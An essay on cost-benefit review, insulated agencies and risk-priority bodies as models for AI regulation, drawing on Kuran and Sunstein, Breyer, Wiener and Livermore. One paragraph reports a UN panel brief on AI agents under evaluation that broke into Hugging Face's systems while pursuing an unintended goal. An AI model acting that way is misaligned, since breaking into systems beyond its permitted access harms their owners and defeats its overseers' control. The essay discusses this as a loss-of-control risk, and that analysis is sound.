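# Cost-benefit review, insulated agencies and risk-priority bodies as models for AI regulation

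## Two ways regulation can go wrong: false alarms and missed warnings

Cost-benefit review, insulated agencies and risk-priority bodies are three ways for a government to decide which dangers to regulate, and how strictly. Cost-benefit review requires officials to estimate a rule's gains and losses, in money where possible, before they adopt it. An insulated agency is set up to protect its officials from short-term pressure from the public, politicians or industry. A risk-priority body compares dangers across many agencies and directs attention and money to the largest. All three had prominent American advocates in the 1990s. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, wanted an office to rank risks. The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), wanted civil servants to have better protection against mass demands for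 new rules. They thought public scares were pushing the US government into expensive action against small risks while larger ones went unaddressed.

The same institutions are now candidates for regulating artificial intelligence. Some experts warn that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could cause a catastrophe, while others think these warnings are overblown. An institution that calms public alarm will prevent a wasteful law if the warnings are wrong, but may delay action against an unprecedented danger if they are right.

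Regulators can err in two ways. A false alarm is strong action against a risk that proves small or absent. A missed warning is a failure to act, despite available evidence, on a risk that proves real. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

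### How a scare becomes a law

An availability cascade is the self-reinforcing spread of a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it and the harder it becomes to doubt in public. Kuran and Sunstein base the idea on one fact about individual minds and two about groups.

The availability heuristic, described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example. This is often sensible for someone with little time and no statistics, but it misleads when the memorable dangers are not the common ones. In 1996 about 100 Americans died in some 500,000 collisions between cars and deer. Few people fear deer, because the news seldom covers such deaths, whereas reports of industrial waste dumps are very common.

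A second factor is that most people learn about risks from other people. Hardly anyone who worries about a water supply has tested the water. The first person to voice a worry gives the second a reason to share it, and the two together give the third a better reason. Ten people may end up agreeing because of one person's guess. Kuran and Sunstein stress that nobody in this chain need be irrational, since people without information of their own usually do well to consult their neighbours' beliefs. The resulting consensus can be wide but fragile, because it rests on so little information.

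The remaining factor is social pressure. Someone who doubts the danger may keep quiet, or even profess alarm, to avoid looking stupid or callous. Officials do this in advance, in case the public later comes to see a spill as a disaster. Because these doubts stay hidden, even someone who sincerely wants to know the truth finds nobody who disagrees, and assumes that everyone agrees because they know the danger is real. In the social psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people often gave a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone else in the room had given it, but far fewer did so when even one other person gave a different answer.

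An invented case shows how these parts work together. Suppose a school reseals its floors with a product that gives off a trace of solvent, and the true harm is one mild illness a year in the whole country. A boy gets headaches that week, and his mother tells other parents that the floors are to blame. Her neighbour knows nothing about solvents, but worries because a sensible woman is worried. The school nurse thinks the dose is far too small to matter, but she says she shares the concern because she has just watched parents at a meeting turn on a father who asked about doses. A reporter finds that everyone who will talk is alarmed, including the nurse, and writes the story. Parents in other towns now think of it whenever a child has a headache, and more cases reach the newspaper. A state legislator facing an election in the autumn introduces a ban. Colleagues who doubt the need for it have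 nothing to gain by voting no, so it passes, and schools spend millions on new floors. Two years later toxicologists publish reassuring results, but no politician wants to sponsor a repeal because it would allow the solvent back into classrooms.

Kuran and Sunstein give Love Canal, in New York State, as a real example of a false alarm. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned waterway with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, and a neighbourhood later grew up around it. The canal overflowed in 1976. In 1978, after frightening stories in the local press, a resident named Lois Gibbs organised protests that reached national television. The state agreed to relocate 239 families, and in 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up waste sites, with $1.6 billion to spend over five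 years; by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. A panel appointed by the state's governor had endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its findings had no visible effect on events.

Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody ever proved the contamination to be a significant risk to anyone. This does not prove that the site was safe, and a resident in 1978 could not have known what studies would find in 1982. The case is better evidence of how the decision was made than of whether it was wrong. Kuran and Sunstein also cite figures that put the cost of American safety rules at anywhere from $100,000 to well over $10 million for each life saved. They attribute part of the spread to cascades, but acknowledge that the law professor Lisa Heinzerling has questioned such data.

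Kuran and Sunstein think cascades can also do good by breaking a silence that protects a real harm, and they count the struggle for black civil rights among the movements that cascades helped. But cascades can also suppress warnings. If people who speak of a grave danger get a reputation for fanaticism, others who privately agree will stop speaking, and the danger drops out of public discussion. Kuran and Sunstein use global warming as a hypothetical example, and they accept that overlooking dangers in this way can account for large numbers of premature deaths. They want officials to act on serious problems that citizens overlook as well as resist demands based on false information.

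Still, their three detailed cases (Love Canal, the apple pesticide Alar and the crash of TWA Flight 800) all involve excessive alarm, and neglected dangers appear mostly in passing and in footnotes. The reforms they proposed in 1999 reflect that emphasis. Applying the theory to AI is difficult because a true belief can spread by cascade as easily as a false one, so a regulator who has correctly identified a cascade still does not know how large the danger is. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, added that the examples that come to people's minds depend partly on their prior leanings, cultural and otherwise. This applies to officials as well as the public.

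### When experts worry more than the public

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the public tends to worry more than experts about familiar, vivid risks.

The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which each user of a shared resource, such as a fishery, gains by taking more until nothing is left. Societies often escape it because the decline is gradual and they can learn from it. Catches shrink, prices rise, and people agree on limits. In a 2005 review of Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* and Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, two books on disaster, Wiener contrasts this with events such as a large asteroid strike or an attack with an engineered pathogen. These may happen without any gradual decline beforehand and leave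 no time to respond.

Wiener gives three reasons why people neglect such events. The first is what he calls the unavailability heuristic. Nobody can recall a catastrophe of this kind, so the chance of one feels like zero. The second is mass numbing. People are moved by a single identifiable victim, but their concern does not grow in proportion as the toll rises to thousands and then millions. The third is underdeterrence. Law discourages dangerous conduct largely by threatening lawsuits, fines or prison afterwards, and that threat is weaker if the disaster would leave no victims to bring a lawsuit, no court to hear it and no culprit to punish.

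Ordinary politics makes the neglect worse. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) points out that whoever pays to prevent a pandemic captures only a fraction of the benefit, so everyone has a reason to let someone else pay. Voters also seldom reward a politician for averting a disaster that might have come fifty years later.

The reversal may not hold for every rare risk. Wiener cites research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others which found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare ones that they dread. A rare event may therefore frighten people a great deal if they can picture it. The public could neglect the risk of an AI catastrophe because nobody has lived through one, or dread it because films have shown what one might look like. Greater worry among experts also does not prove that the experts are right. A research field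 is a small community whose members talk mainly to one another, and Kuran and Sunstein observe that cascades can occur inside such communities.

Wiener's second claim, which matters more for the design of institutions, is that the best argument for taking precautions early is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. Regulators are uncertain about nearly everything new, but they can permit a new food additive, watch for illness and withdraw it if illness appears. The mistake does harm, but they can learn from it and correct it. Trial and error doesn't work for a catastrophe that destroys the capacity to correct mistakes. On this view, a regulator should sort technologies by whether society could recover from being wrong about them, and save early precaution for those where it could not.

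Precaution on these terms will produce false alarms, and Wiener's review discusses Diamond's point that a warning system that never gives a false alarm must be missing some real dangers. Suppose that a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 trillion. It is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss exceeds one in a thousand. A government that bought a thousand such precautions, each against a separate danger with exactly a one-in-a-thousand chance, could expect to break even, and about 999 of the purchases would later look like false alarms. A false alarm is therefore not always a mistake, and critics who judge an institution only by the predicted disasters that did not happen will judge it too harshly.

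This reasoning needs a limit, because the lower the probability officials are willing to consider, the more doomsdays they can imagine. Wiener concedes that at the extreme this makes setting priorities nearly impossible. Precautions can also create catastrophic risks of their own. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

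### Dangers without a loss record

The thousand precautions were easy to assess because the example came with a probability. Insurers use actuarial data, or records of past losses, to estimate the frequency and size of future ones. A car insurer, for example, can draw on millions of collisions. The economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" for situations in which people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. Under Knightian uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities. Phillips-Robins quotes John Maynard Keynes's examples from 1937, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

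Some economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman argued that people behave as if they had assigned a probability to every event, whatever they say. A commuter who calls the chance of a terrorist attack unknowable and then boards the subway has in effect judged it negligible. Phillips-Robins agrees with Friedman and extends the argument to government, where choosing to do nothing is also a bet. The philosopher Jon Elster replies that one could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Both points can be true, because a decision may imply a probability that carries almost no information. For catastrophes without known probabilities, Sunstein later proposed using the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

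The record of everyday losses from AI is merely short. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), reports that no systematic history of claims exists yet. The study uses assumed scenarios and draws on records from neighbouring fields, such as cyber insurance, to check the likely size of losses but not their frequency. Insurers began in much the same way with cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics. The gap should narrow as claims accumulate.

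The gap for catastrophes will not narrow in that way. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what makes a danger insurable, and three of its conditions matter most here: insurers must be able to assess the odds and severity, losses must be largely independent across customers, and the largest possible loss must have a limit. AI makes the second condition hard to meet even short of catastrophe, since thousands of companies may build on the same few models, and one faulty model could set off claims from all of them at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the ceiling for private insurers somewhere above the low tens of billions of dollars. It considers events beyond that ceiling, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological or nuclear weapons, nearly uninsurable. Existing policies already leave out much of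 this risk through exclusions and limits on each claim, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

So a regulator who looks for a market price on the danger will find hardly any, and would be wrong to take that as a sign of safety. There is no loss record for an AI catastrophe on that scale because none has happened. Years without one are weak reassurance, because next year's systems will be more capable than the ones used in those years. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for risks from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

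A rule requiring recorded harm before officials act would have prevented the ban on floor sealant, but it would also block every measure against a catastrophe that has not yet occurred. Without the rule, officials must decide which dangers are credible without a record of harm, while facing the social pressures that Kuran and Sunstein describe. Can one institution guard against both false alarms and missed warnings?

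## The reforms Kuran and Sunstein proposed in 1999

Kuran and Sunstein proposed seven instruments rather than a single institution that could do both jobs. The instruments, which range from libel suits to a public website, would act at different points in a cascade. They note that the US Constitution already provides some protection, because a panic in one chamber of Congress cannot produce a law unless the other chamber agrees. They wanted more such safeguards but only sketched the designs.

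### From the first rumour to the courtroom

Product defamation laws aim to stop cascades early by deterring the false statements that start them. By 1999 twelve states had passed such laws, which let producers of perishable food sue people who spread falsehoods about it. Texas beef producers sued the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey and lost, apparently because they had no evidence that she had said anything she knew to be untrue. Kuran and Sunstein argue that correcting a false statement, the usual remedy, often fails once a cascade is under way. A newspaper that holds back a frightening story to check it loses readers to a rival that prints it, and people who know better are afraid to defend the product in public. Still, Kuran and Sunstein think only that the laws are at least as likely to do good as harm, and they admit that they lack the evidence to be sure.

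The Risk Information Site would act a little later, when people with no knowledge of their own adopt their neighbours' beliefs. This website would list dangers with the probability, or range of probabilities, of each. The top layer would be simple enough for a high-school student, with more technical layers underneath. In the floor-sealant example, a worried parent could have looked up the solvent before passing the story on. If no credible tests existed, the site's operators or another body would run them at once. Kuran and Sunstein preferred a private operator, on the model of the magazine *Consumer Reports*, because they thought a government site would struggle to stay nonpartisan. The site would also publish two kinds of opinion survey on each controversy, one anonymous and one deliberately not. People like the school nurse could learn from a gap between the results that others privately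 shared their doubts, which would weaken the pressure to feign alarm.

Peer review would inform officials, as the website would inform the public. Outside scientists check the evidence behind a rule before an agency adopts it, so that the agency does not merely act on a popular belief. Kuran and Sunstein think that timely, well-publicised reviews might have contained the Love Canal and Alar scares. But they warn in a footnote that reviewers may be reluctant to question a widely accepted claim if the public will learn their names, and may even contribute to a cascade. Anonymity reduces that problem but does not remove the reviewers' own biases. Kuran and Sunstein add that where prediction is especially hard, experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than ordinary people who understand how little they know. The behaviour of future AI systems is similarly hard to predict,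 so agreement among reviewers should reassure a regulator less about AI than about a pesticide.

Members of Congress who want to keep their seats have little reason to resist public alarm. Each committee deals with its own subject, and few members will say openly that a measure costs too much for each life it saves. Kuran and Sunstein proposed a risk committee with authority over legislation and spending. It would rank dangers, publicise misallocated money and start work on corrections, preferably after public alarm had subsided. They expected lobbyists to lobby it heavily, but hoped that published rankings would show everyone else what each lobby's demands would cost them.

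A cost-benefit requirement applies once alarm has led to a proposed rule. Kuran and Sunstein wanted it to slow regulation and inform decisions, but not to be the basis of every decision. Their best example is a proposal to make young children on aeroplanes sit in their own safety seats. Analysts found that the rule would increase deaths by encouraging families to drive instead, and this finding helped defeat it. Cost-benefit analysis can also favour regulation. Kuran and Sunstein cite studies in which it helped bring about limits on lead in petrol and on chlorofluorocarbons, which thin the ozone layer. It is harder to say whether it can do the same for a catastrophe with no known frequency.

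The White House already had an office that could apply this test. Congress created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in 1980, and President Reagan gave it the job of reviewing new regulations in 1981. Under Reagan and his successor, it mainly pressed agencies to reconsider rules that looked inefficient or excessive. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to give it power over priorities as well. Its staff would investigate popular fears, check whether other researchers could replicate an alarming study, and compare American policy with that of other countries. They would also make sure that major risks received attention. That duty is essential for AI, because an office that only reviews proposed rules will never examine a danger for which no agency has proposed one. If OIRA could not be given these powers, Kuran and Sunstein would have settled for a version of the expert group that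 Breyer had proposed.

Kuran and Sunstein's last proposal was that courts should require plausible evidence that a rule would do more good than harm. Federal law already lets judges strike down "arbitrary" or "capricious" rules. Kuran and Sunstein cite a 1991 case in which a federal appeals court overturned an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ban on asbestos products, partly because the agency had not considered evidence that banning asbestos in brake parts would cause more deaths than it prevented. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, notes that the EPA banned no substances under the same provision in the following decade. This does not prove that the ruling was the cause, but an agency that expects to lose in court has a reason not to regulate. An AI regulator acting before any disaster could show a judge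 only laboratory tests and models.

### Where the 60,000 lives came from

Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that, with better priorities, the US government could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost, or save as many lives as before for up to $31 billion less. The figures come from a 1995 report by a Harvard group on risk management, which relied on an unpublished doctoral thesis by Tammy Tengs. Such comparisons were already familiar in Washington. In 1986 Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, had compiled data on past regulations to help officials judge new ones.

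Tengs and John Graham, who supervised the research, published the results in 1996. They gathered estimates of the cost and effect of 185 life-saving measures, from cancer screening to pollution controls. They calculated what would happen if the country moved money from measures that saved few years of life per dollar to those that saved many.

Heinzerling first objects that money can't be moved away from measures nobody is spending it on. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the EPA had implemented only 11 of these. Tengs later said that the study had treated just 20 of the 185 as wholly unimplemented, so it must have counted at least 59 environmental rules that never took effect as at least partly in force. Tengs replied that, according to the experts she and Graham had interviewed, such measures might have been implemented to some extent without a rule. Heinzerling finds this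 implausible because companies rarely adopt such expensive controls voluntarily.

Heinzerling found other faults in the study. Some measures appear more than once, including a control on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants that appears five times. The study counts only longer human life as a benefit, so a rule gets no credit for preventing a non-fatal illness or protecting a river. Tengs and Graham also discounted future benefits by 5% a year. On her reading of their equations, if a measure saves a 35-year-old who then lives to 77, the final year of that life counts as about an eighth of a year. Discounting puts measures against cancer at a disadvantage, because cancer usually takes decades to develop. At the same rate, the deaths of a billion people 500 years from now would count for less than one death today.

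Heinzerling was not neutral, since her article grew out of testimony against Graham's nomination to run OIRA, the office that Kuran and Sunstein had wanted to strengthen. Graham got the job in 2001 and within a year sent two rules back to the EPA for inadequate analysis. Heinzerling's criticism about the unimplemented rules is still strong, because anyone can check which rules the EPA issued. She could not tell how much the duplicates had inflated the total, because Tengs and Graham had not published enough of their calculations.

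Even if the totals were correct, they would not measure the damage that availability cascades do. More than half of the extra lives saved would have come from medicine, and less than 2% of the gain would have come from reallocating resources within the EPA. Tengs herself denied that the research was an analysis of the regulatory system. A country can underspend on cheap medical care for many reasons unrelated to public scares. The case for the 1999 reforms therefore depends on the theory of cascades and the three histories, which are much weaker evidence than a national total of lives lost.

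### Mistakes or values?

In the late 1980s the EPA compared its experts' views of environmental dangers with the public's. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, reports that the public's leading health worries included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts thought deserved a high level of concern. Indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, ranked high with the experts but near the bottom with the public. Sunstein concluded that ordinary people make many mistakes about risk, and that sensible law will generally follow the statistics.

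Senator Joseph Biden had given the opposite view at Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994, in remarks that Sunstein quotes. Biden said that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do but still fear the reactors more. He thought it presumptuous of experts to assume that people would change their values if they saw the cost-benefit analysis.

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, turned this complaint into a theory. Sunstein's book recommends giving authority to politically insulated experts who use cost-benefit analysis. Kahan and his colleagues argue that people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit their picture of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. They say it also helps explain why experts disagree. If they are right, a government that overrides public fears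 corrects some factual errors but also stops the law from reflecting the kind of society people want. They concede that Sunstein's programme has one good defence on their own terms, which is that experts who discuss only costs and benefits may spare the country a bitter fight over whose way of life the law should endorse.

*Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) responds to a reply by Sunstein. It summarises his basic thesis as the claim that cultural cognition is largely a result of bounded rationality, meaning the shortcuts and biases of people with limited time and information. In this view, a belief that someone holds because it suits their worldview deserves no more deference than one that comes from any other bias. Kahan and Slovic answer that a real commitment to democracy forbids officials from simply dismissing such beliefs.

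Both sides have a point, because some disputes about AI are about values and others are about facts. Two people may agree that a new model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to allow it. One of them may object that a few companies are imposing the risk on everyone else, and nobody could refute that objection by citing probabilities. But if someone wrongly believes that a particular model can already disable a power grid, an official can correct them without disrespect. The difficult cases are those in which people's values influence what they believe about the facts. A person who distrusts big business may find warnings about AI companies convincing for that reason, while an admirer of technology entrepreneurs may dismiss the same warnings.

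The objection applies less to the 1999 article than to Sunstein's later book, because Kuran and Sunstein accept that people may reasonably find one risk less acceptable than another of the same size, and that democratic policy may therefore depart from experts' rankings. Their proposed website is more vulnerable. *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (2006) calls it a mistake to think that the public disagrees about risk because the science is insufficient or hard to find. If that is right, putting the science online will change fewer minds than Kuran and Sunstein hoped.

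### An information site for AI

Two bodies now do for AI much of what the website was meant to do, though they write mainly for governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which was commissioned by the countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. The first edition came out in January 2025, and within a year its leaders had decided that annual reports were too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, introduced shorter "Key Updates" to fill the gaps. The second update, *International AI Safety Report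 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management in November 2025. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly established its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, raises the same evidence dilemma as the International AI Safety Report. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027.

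The latest publication of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is a brief on a single incident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about. The agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed them to. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

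This approach partly settles what an information site can post when nobody agrees on a probability. The site can list the conditions a catastrophe would require, which of them have already occurred, and what evidence would make the danger look larger or smaller. Kuran and Sunstein expected scientists to disagree about some risks, and wanted the site to set out the opposing arguments so that readers could compare them. Their anonymous surveys would also be useful here, since a researcher may give one answer in front of an employer and another in private.

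An average of expert guesses would be much less useful. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at one in a million, one in 10,000, one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in five. The average is about 4%, almost entirely because of the last expert, while the median is one in 1,000. A site that posted either figure alone would hide how much the experts disagree.

General warnings do not help much either. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. The site was originally meant to let people compare dangers, such as a trace of pesticide on apples and a poor diet. Without a number, readers cannot compare an AI catastrophe with a pandemic. Some will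 take the missing number to mean that there is no risk, and others will assume the worst.

People must also trust the site. Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the UN Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. If he believes this, he has good reason to say it. But someone who already doubts the warnings may see both reports as one man's opinion, even though more than 100 experts contributed to one and 40 sit on the panel behind the other.

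Critics on the other side think the UN panel is too gentle with the industry. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's supposedly neutral definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems, and so obscures who is accountable for them. A private operator, which Kuran and Sunstein preferred, would not settle this dispute, because it too would have to define AI.

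### Lawsuits against people who warn

Of these reforms, product defamation law transfers worst to AI. Suppose a state extended its food defamation law to AI models, and an engineer told a reporter that her company's next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the law punished only deliberate falsehoods, she would probably win, because she believed what she said. But she would still have to go through a lawsuit, and the test results that supported her would be on her employer's computers. Seeing this, her colleagues would likely be less willing to speak publicly about risks.

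Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may stop knowledgeable people from discussing real dangers, and that more people may die as a result. They suggest requiring losing plaintiffs to pay all the legal costs, which would help the engineer only after the verdict. They also mention liability for careless falsehoods, but they call it most controversial and do not adopt it. Under that rule, the engineer might have to show that she took reasonable care over a forecast that nobody can yet check.

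The argument for the food laws is also weaker for AI. A false rumour can ruin a fruit grower because the crop rots before the truth comes out. An AI model does not spoil, so a company with good test results has time to publish them and win its customers back. Silence could do far more harm than it does with fruit, because a few employees may be the only people who have seen a dangerous result. The law would also be one-sided, since it would punish an engineer who knowingly exaggerated a danger but not an executive who knowingly denied one. Legislators could extend it to false reassurances, but the engineer would still have a reason to say nothing.

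## Breyer's risk-priority group and a version of it for AI

The expert group that Kuran and Sunstein named as their fallback came from Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), a short book based on his lectures at Harvard Law School. Breyer thought American regulators were mostly intelligent and well-meaning. But nobody in government had the job of comparing the dangers that different agencies dealt with.

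### Tunnel vision, random agendas and inconsistency

Zubler's (1994) review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle* sets out the faults Breyer found. One was tunnel vision, in which an agency pursues its own goal so zealously that it spends a great deal to remove the last small part of a risk. Zubler quotes Christopher DeMuth, a budget official under Reagan, who complained of regulators insisting on a 95% reduction when a 90% reduction would cost half as much, which means the last five percentage points cost as much as the first ninety.

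Breyer's best-known example of tunnel vision is a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. A private party had agreed to clean the soil until a child could safely eat it 70 days a year. The EPA wanted another $9.3 million of work to raise that to 245 days. Stephen Williams, another federal appeals judge, notes in *Risk Regulations and Its Hazards* (1995), his review of the book, that no children lived nearby, nobody was likely to build homes there, and at least half of the chemicals would disperse by 2000 anyway.

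Senator Biden, who chaired Breyer's confirmation hearings, saw the case differently. He pointed out that the area's zoning allowed single-family homes, and that the EPA was thinking of children who might play there in future (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Nomination of Stephen G. Breyer to Be an Associate Justice*, 1995). So even this example, which looks like plain waste, depended on a forecast about who would live on the land. Breyer, who had written the appeals court's opinion against the EPA, told Biden that the case was unusual because the agency had asked a court to weigh the evidence instead of completing its own procedure.

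Breyer also thought agencies' agendas were close to random, because the risks they worked on depended largely on publicity. Radon got little attention for this reason. Williams adds that each congressional subcommittee tends to think the problem it has studied is the most important one.

Agencies were also inconsistent. For each life saved, an aviation rule on cabin fires cost about $100,000, while an EPA rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. Heinzerling has questioned data of this kind, but another of Breyer's examples doesn't depend on putting a price on life. The EPA proposed rules on sewage sludge that would have saved one life every five years but killed two people a year by increasing the burning of waste.

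Breyer blamed these faults on a vicious circle of public fear, congressional reaction and scientific uncertainty. The United States had about 26,000 waste dumps, and roughly half of all places have above-average cancer rates, so many dumps were bound to be near a cluster of cancers by chance. Stories about a few of these clusters alarm the public. Congress responds with strict laws, and agencies enforce them strictly because they expect more criticism at hearings for leniency than for severity. The science is too uncertain to show that the resulting limits are right, so they look arbitrary, the public trusts the agencies less, and pressure for stricter laws grows. Breyer's circle differs from an availability cascade, which spreads from person to person, because the government's own failures keep the fear going.

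### A small group with a long reach

Breyer's remedy was a small central group of civil servants in the White House budget office, which also houses OIRA. A new career path would first take them through several agencies. An official might work on pesticides at the EPA and then on workplace chemicals at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and would join the group knowing how both agencies estimated deaths. The group would have authority over many agencies, so it could make their methods consistent and direct their efforts to the largest risks. It would also need enough prestige for agencies to respect its judgement.

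Breyer wanted the body to be independent, but he put it in the budget office, which serves the president. Zubler notes that Congress already suspected that office of being the president's political tool. Career officials might resist a frightened public or an angry subcommittee, but they would find it harder to resist the White House.

Breyer hoped that such a group would gradually earn the public's trust through competent and fair work. He pointed to the armed forces, which Americans continued to trust while they lost faith in other institutions. The comparison is weak for rare catastrophes. An army can point to a war it has won, but if a risk office spent ten years guarding against an AI catastrophe and none occurred, nobody could tell whether the office had prevented it or the danger had never been real.

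### Elitism, lobbying and doubtful numbers

Biden called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist", as Zubler recounts, and consumer groups were just as hostile to letting insulated officials make life-and-death decisions. Breyer had already answered this charge in his book, where he wrote that "representative democracy is not undemocratic". He argued that a single group would turn many separate decisions into fewer policy choices and publish the criteria behind them, so that Congress and the public could see what the government was doing and why.

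This answers the complaint about secrecy well, because many voters could understand one published ranking of AI dangers, while few could follow hundreds of rules from a dozen agencies. It answers the complaint about control less well, because a voter who disliked the ranking would still have to persuade Congress to overrule the people who wrote it. Zubler accepts the democratic argument up to a point but worries that Breyer set no clear limit to the group's authority. For example, Breyer thought that someone reading a drug label wants to know what to do rather than how likely harm is. Zubler replies that patients differ in their goals and attitudes to risk, so no single instruction suits them all.

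Williams doubts the group would work even if the president could staff it. He admires Breyer's account of inconsistent regulation but says it almost completely neglects interest groups, and he asks whether a "SWAT team of technocrats" could neutralise them. The worry is greater for AI, where a few companies have billions of dollars at stake and employ many of the people who understand the technology. A central office would also let lobbyists concentrate their efforts on one body.

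The economist Robert Pollak (1995), in *Regulating Risks*, separates risk assessment, which estimates how large a danger is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Breyer's plan depends on the public trusting the assessments, and Pollak questions whether they can ever be scientific enough to earn that trust.

Estimates of the risk from chemicals can be very uncertain. Scientists may find that a large dose causes cancer in 50 of 100 rats and assume that a thousandth of the dose would cause it in 50 of 100,000 people. But the chemical may affect people differently, and the effect may not shrink in proportion to the dose. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, submitted a critique of Breyer's views to the 1994 hearings. In *Could Justice Breyer Be Hazardous to Our Health?*, he writes that estimates can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the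 mathematical model used. He accuses Breyer of relying on experts who gloss over this uncertainty, many of whom work for or are funded by the regulated industries. McGarity prefers to err on the side of safety. He accepts that this will sometimes mean acting against small risks, but thinks it also helps to prevent disasters such as Chernobyl.

McGarity's criticism matters more for AI than for chemicals. Toxicologists who doubt a result can repeat the experiment on more rats, but nobody can estimate how often AI catastrophes happen by repeating them. If experts could not agree on a number for the risk from chemicals, a group that ranked AI dangers would have to admit that some of its rankings were judgements.

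### A danger for which nobody has proposed a rule

Breyer modelled his group on OIRA, which usually acts only after an agency has proposed something. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) argues that cost-benefit analysis has done so little about catastrophes mainly because OIRA waits for these proposals. If an agency proposed labels for AI-generated images, for example, OIRA would study the labels, but nobody would study the lack of any rule on AI systems that help people design viruses.

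This gap would do little harm if agencies always regulated as much as they could, because they would then only need to be restrained. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and mandates. Livermore calls the general picture of overactive agencies a caricature. Agency heads do not earn more when their agencies' budgets grow, and some appointees have wanted to shrink the agencies they ran. Companies may lobby for rules that burden their competitors, but they also lobby against being regulated at all.

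The law also favours inaction. A company can challenge a new rule in court and may get it struck down after the agency has worked on it for years. People who want a rule can sue to compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but Livermore says the burden on them is so heavy that the right to sue has almost no effect.

Breyer's observation that Congress punishes leniency applies mainly to dangers already in the news, because a subcommittee does not hold hearings about a danger that none of its members has noticed. The observation therefore conflicts less with the preceding argument than it seems to.

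Livermore thinks catastrophic risks are especially easy to neglect. Often no agency is responsible for them, and when he wrote in 2022, none had taken the lead on advanced AI as the EPA had on climate change. Most of the potential victims cannot vote in American elections, because they live abroad or have not been born. Some risks are also tiny in the short term but substantial over long periods. An asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance each year has a one-in-100,000 chance in a given decade, but about a 5% chance over 50,000 years. Wiener describes how people neglect unfamiliar disasters, and Livermore suggests that they also play down a danger when they dislike the remedy. Someone who values economic freedom may find it easier to doubt warnings about AI than to accept government supervision of it. Like Wiener, Livermore concedes that people can also overreact to vivid catastrophes.

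### What the prompt letters achieved

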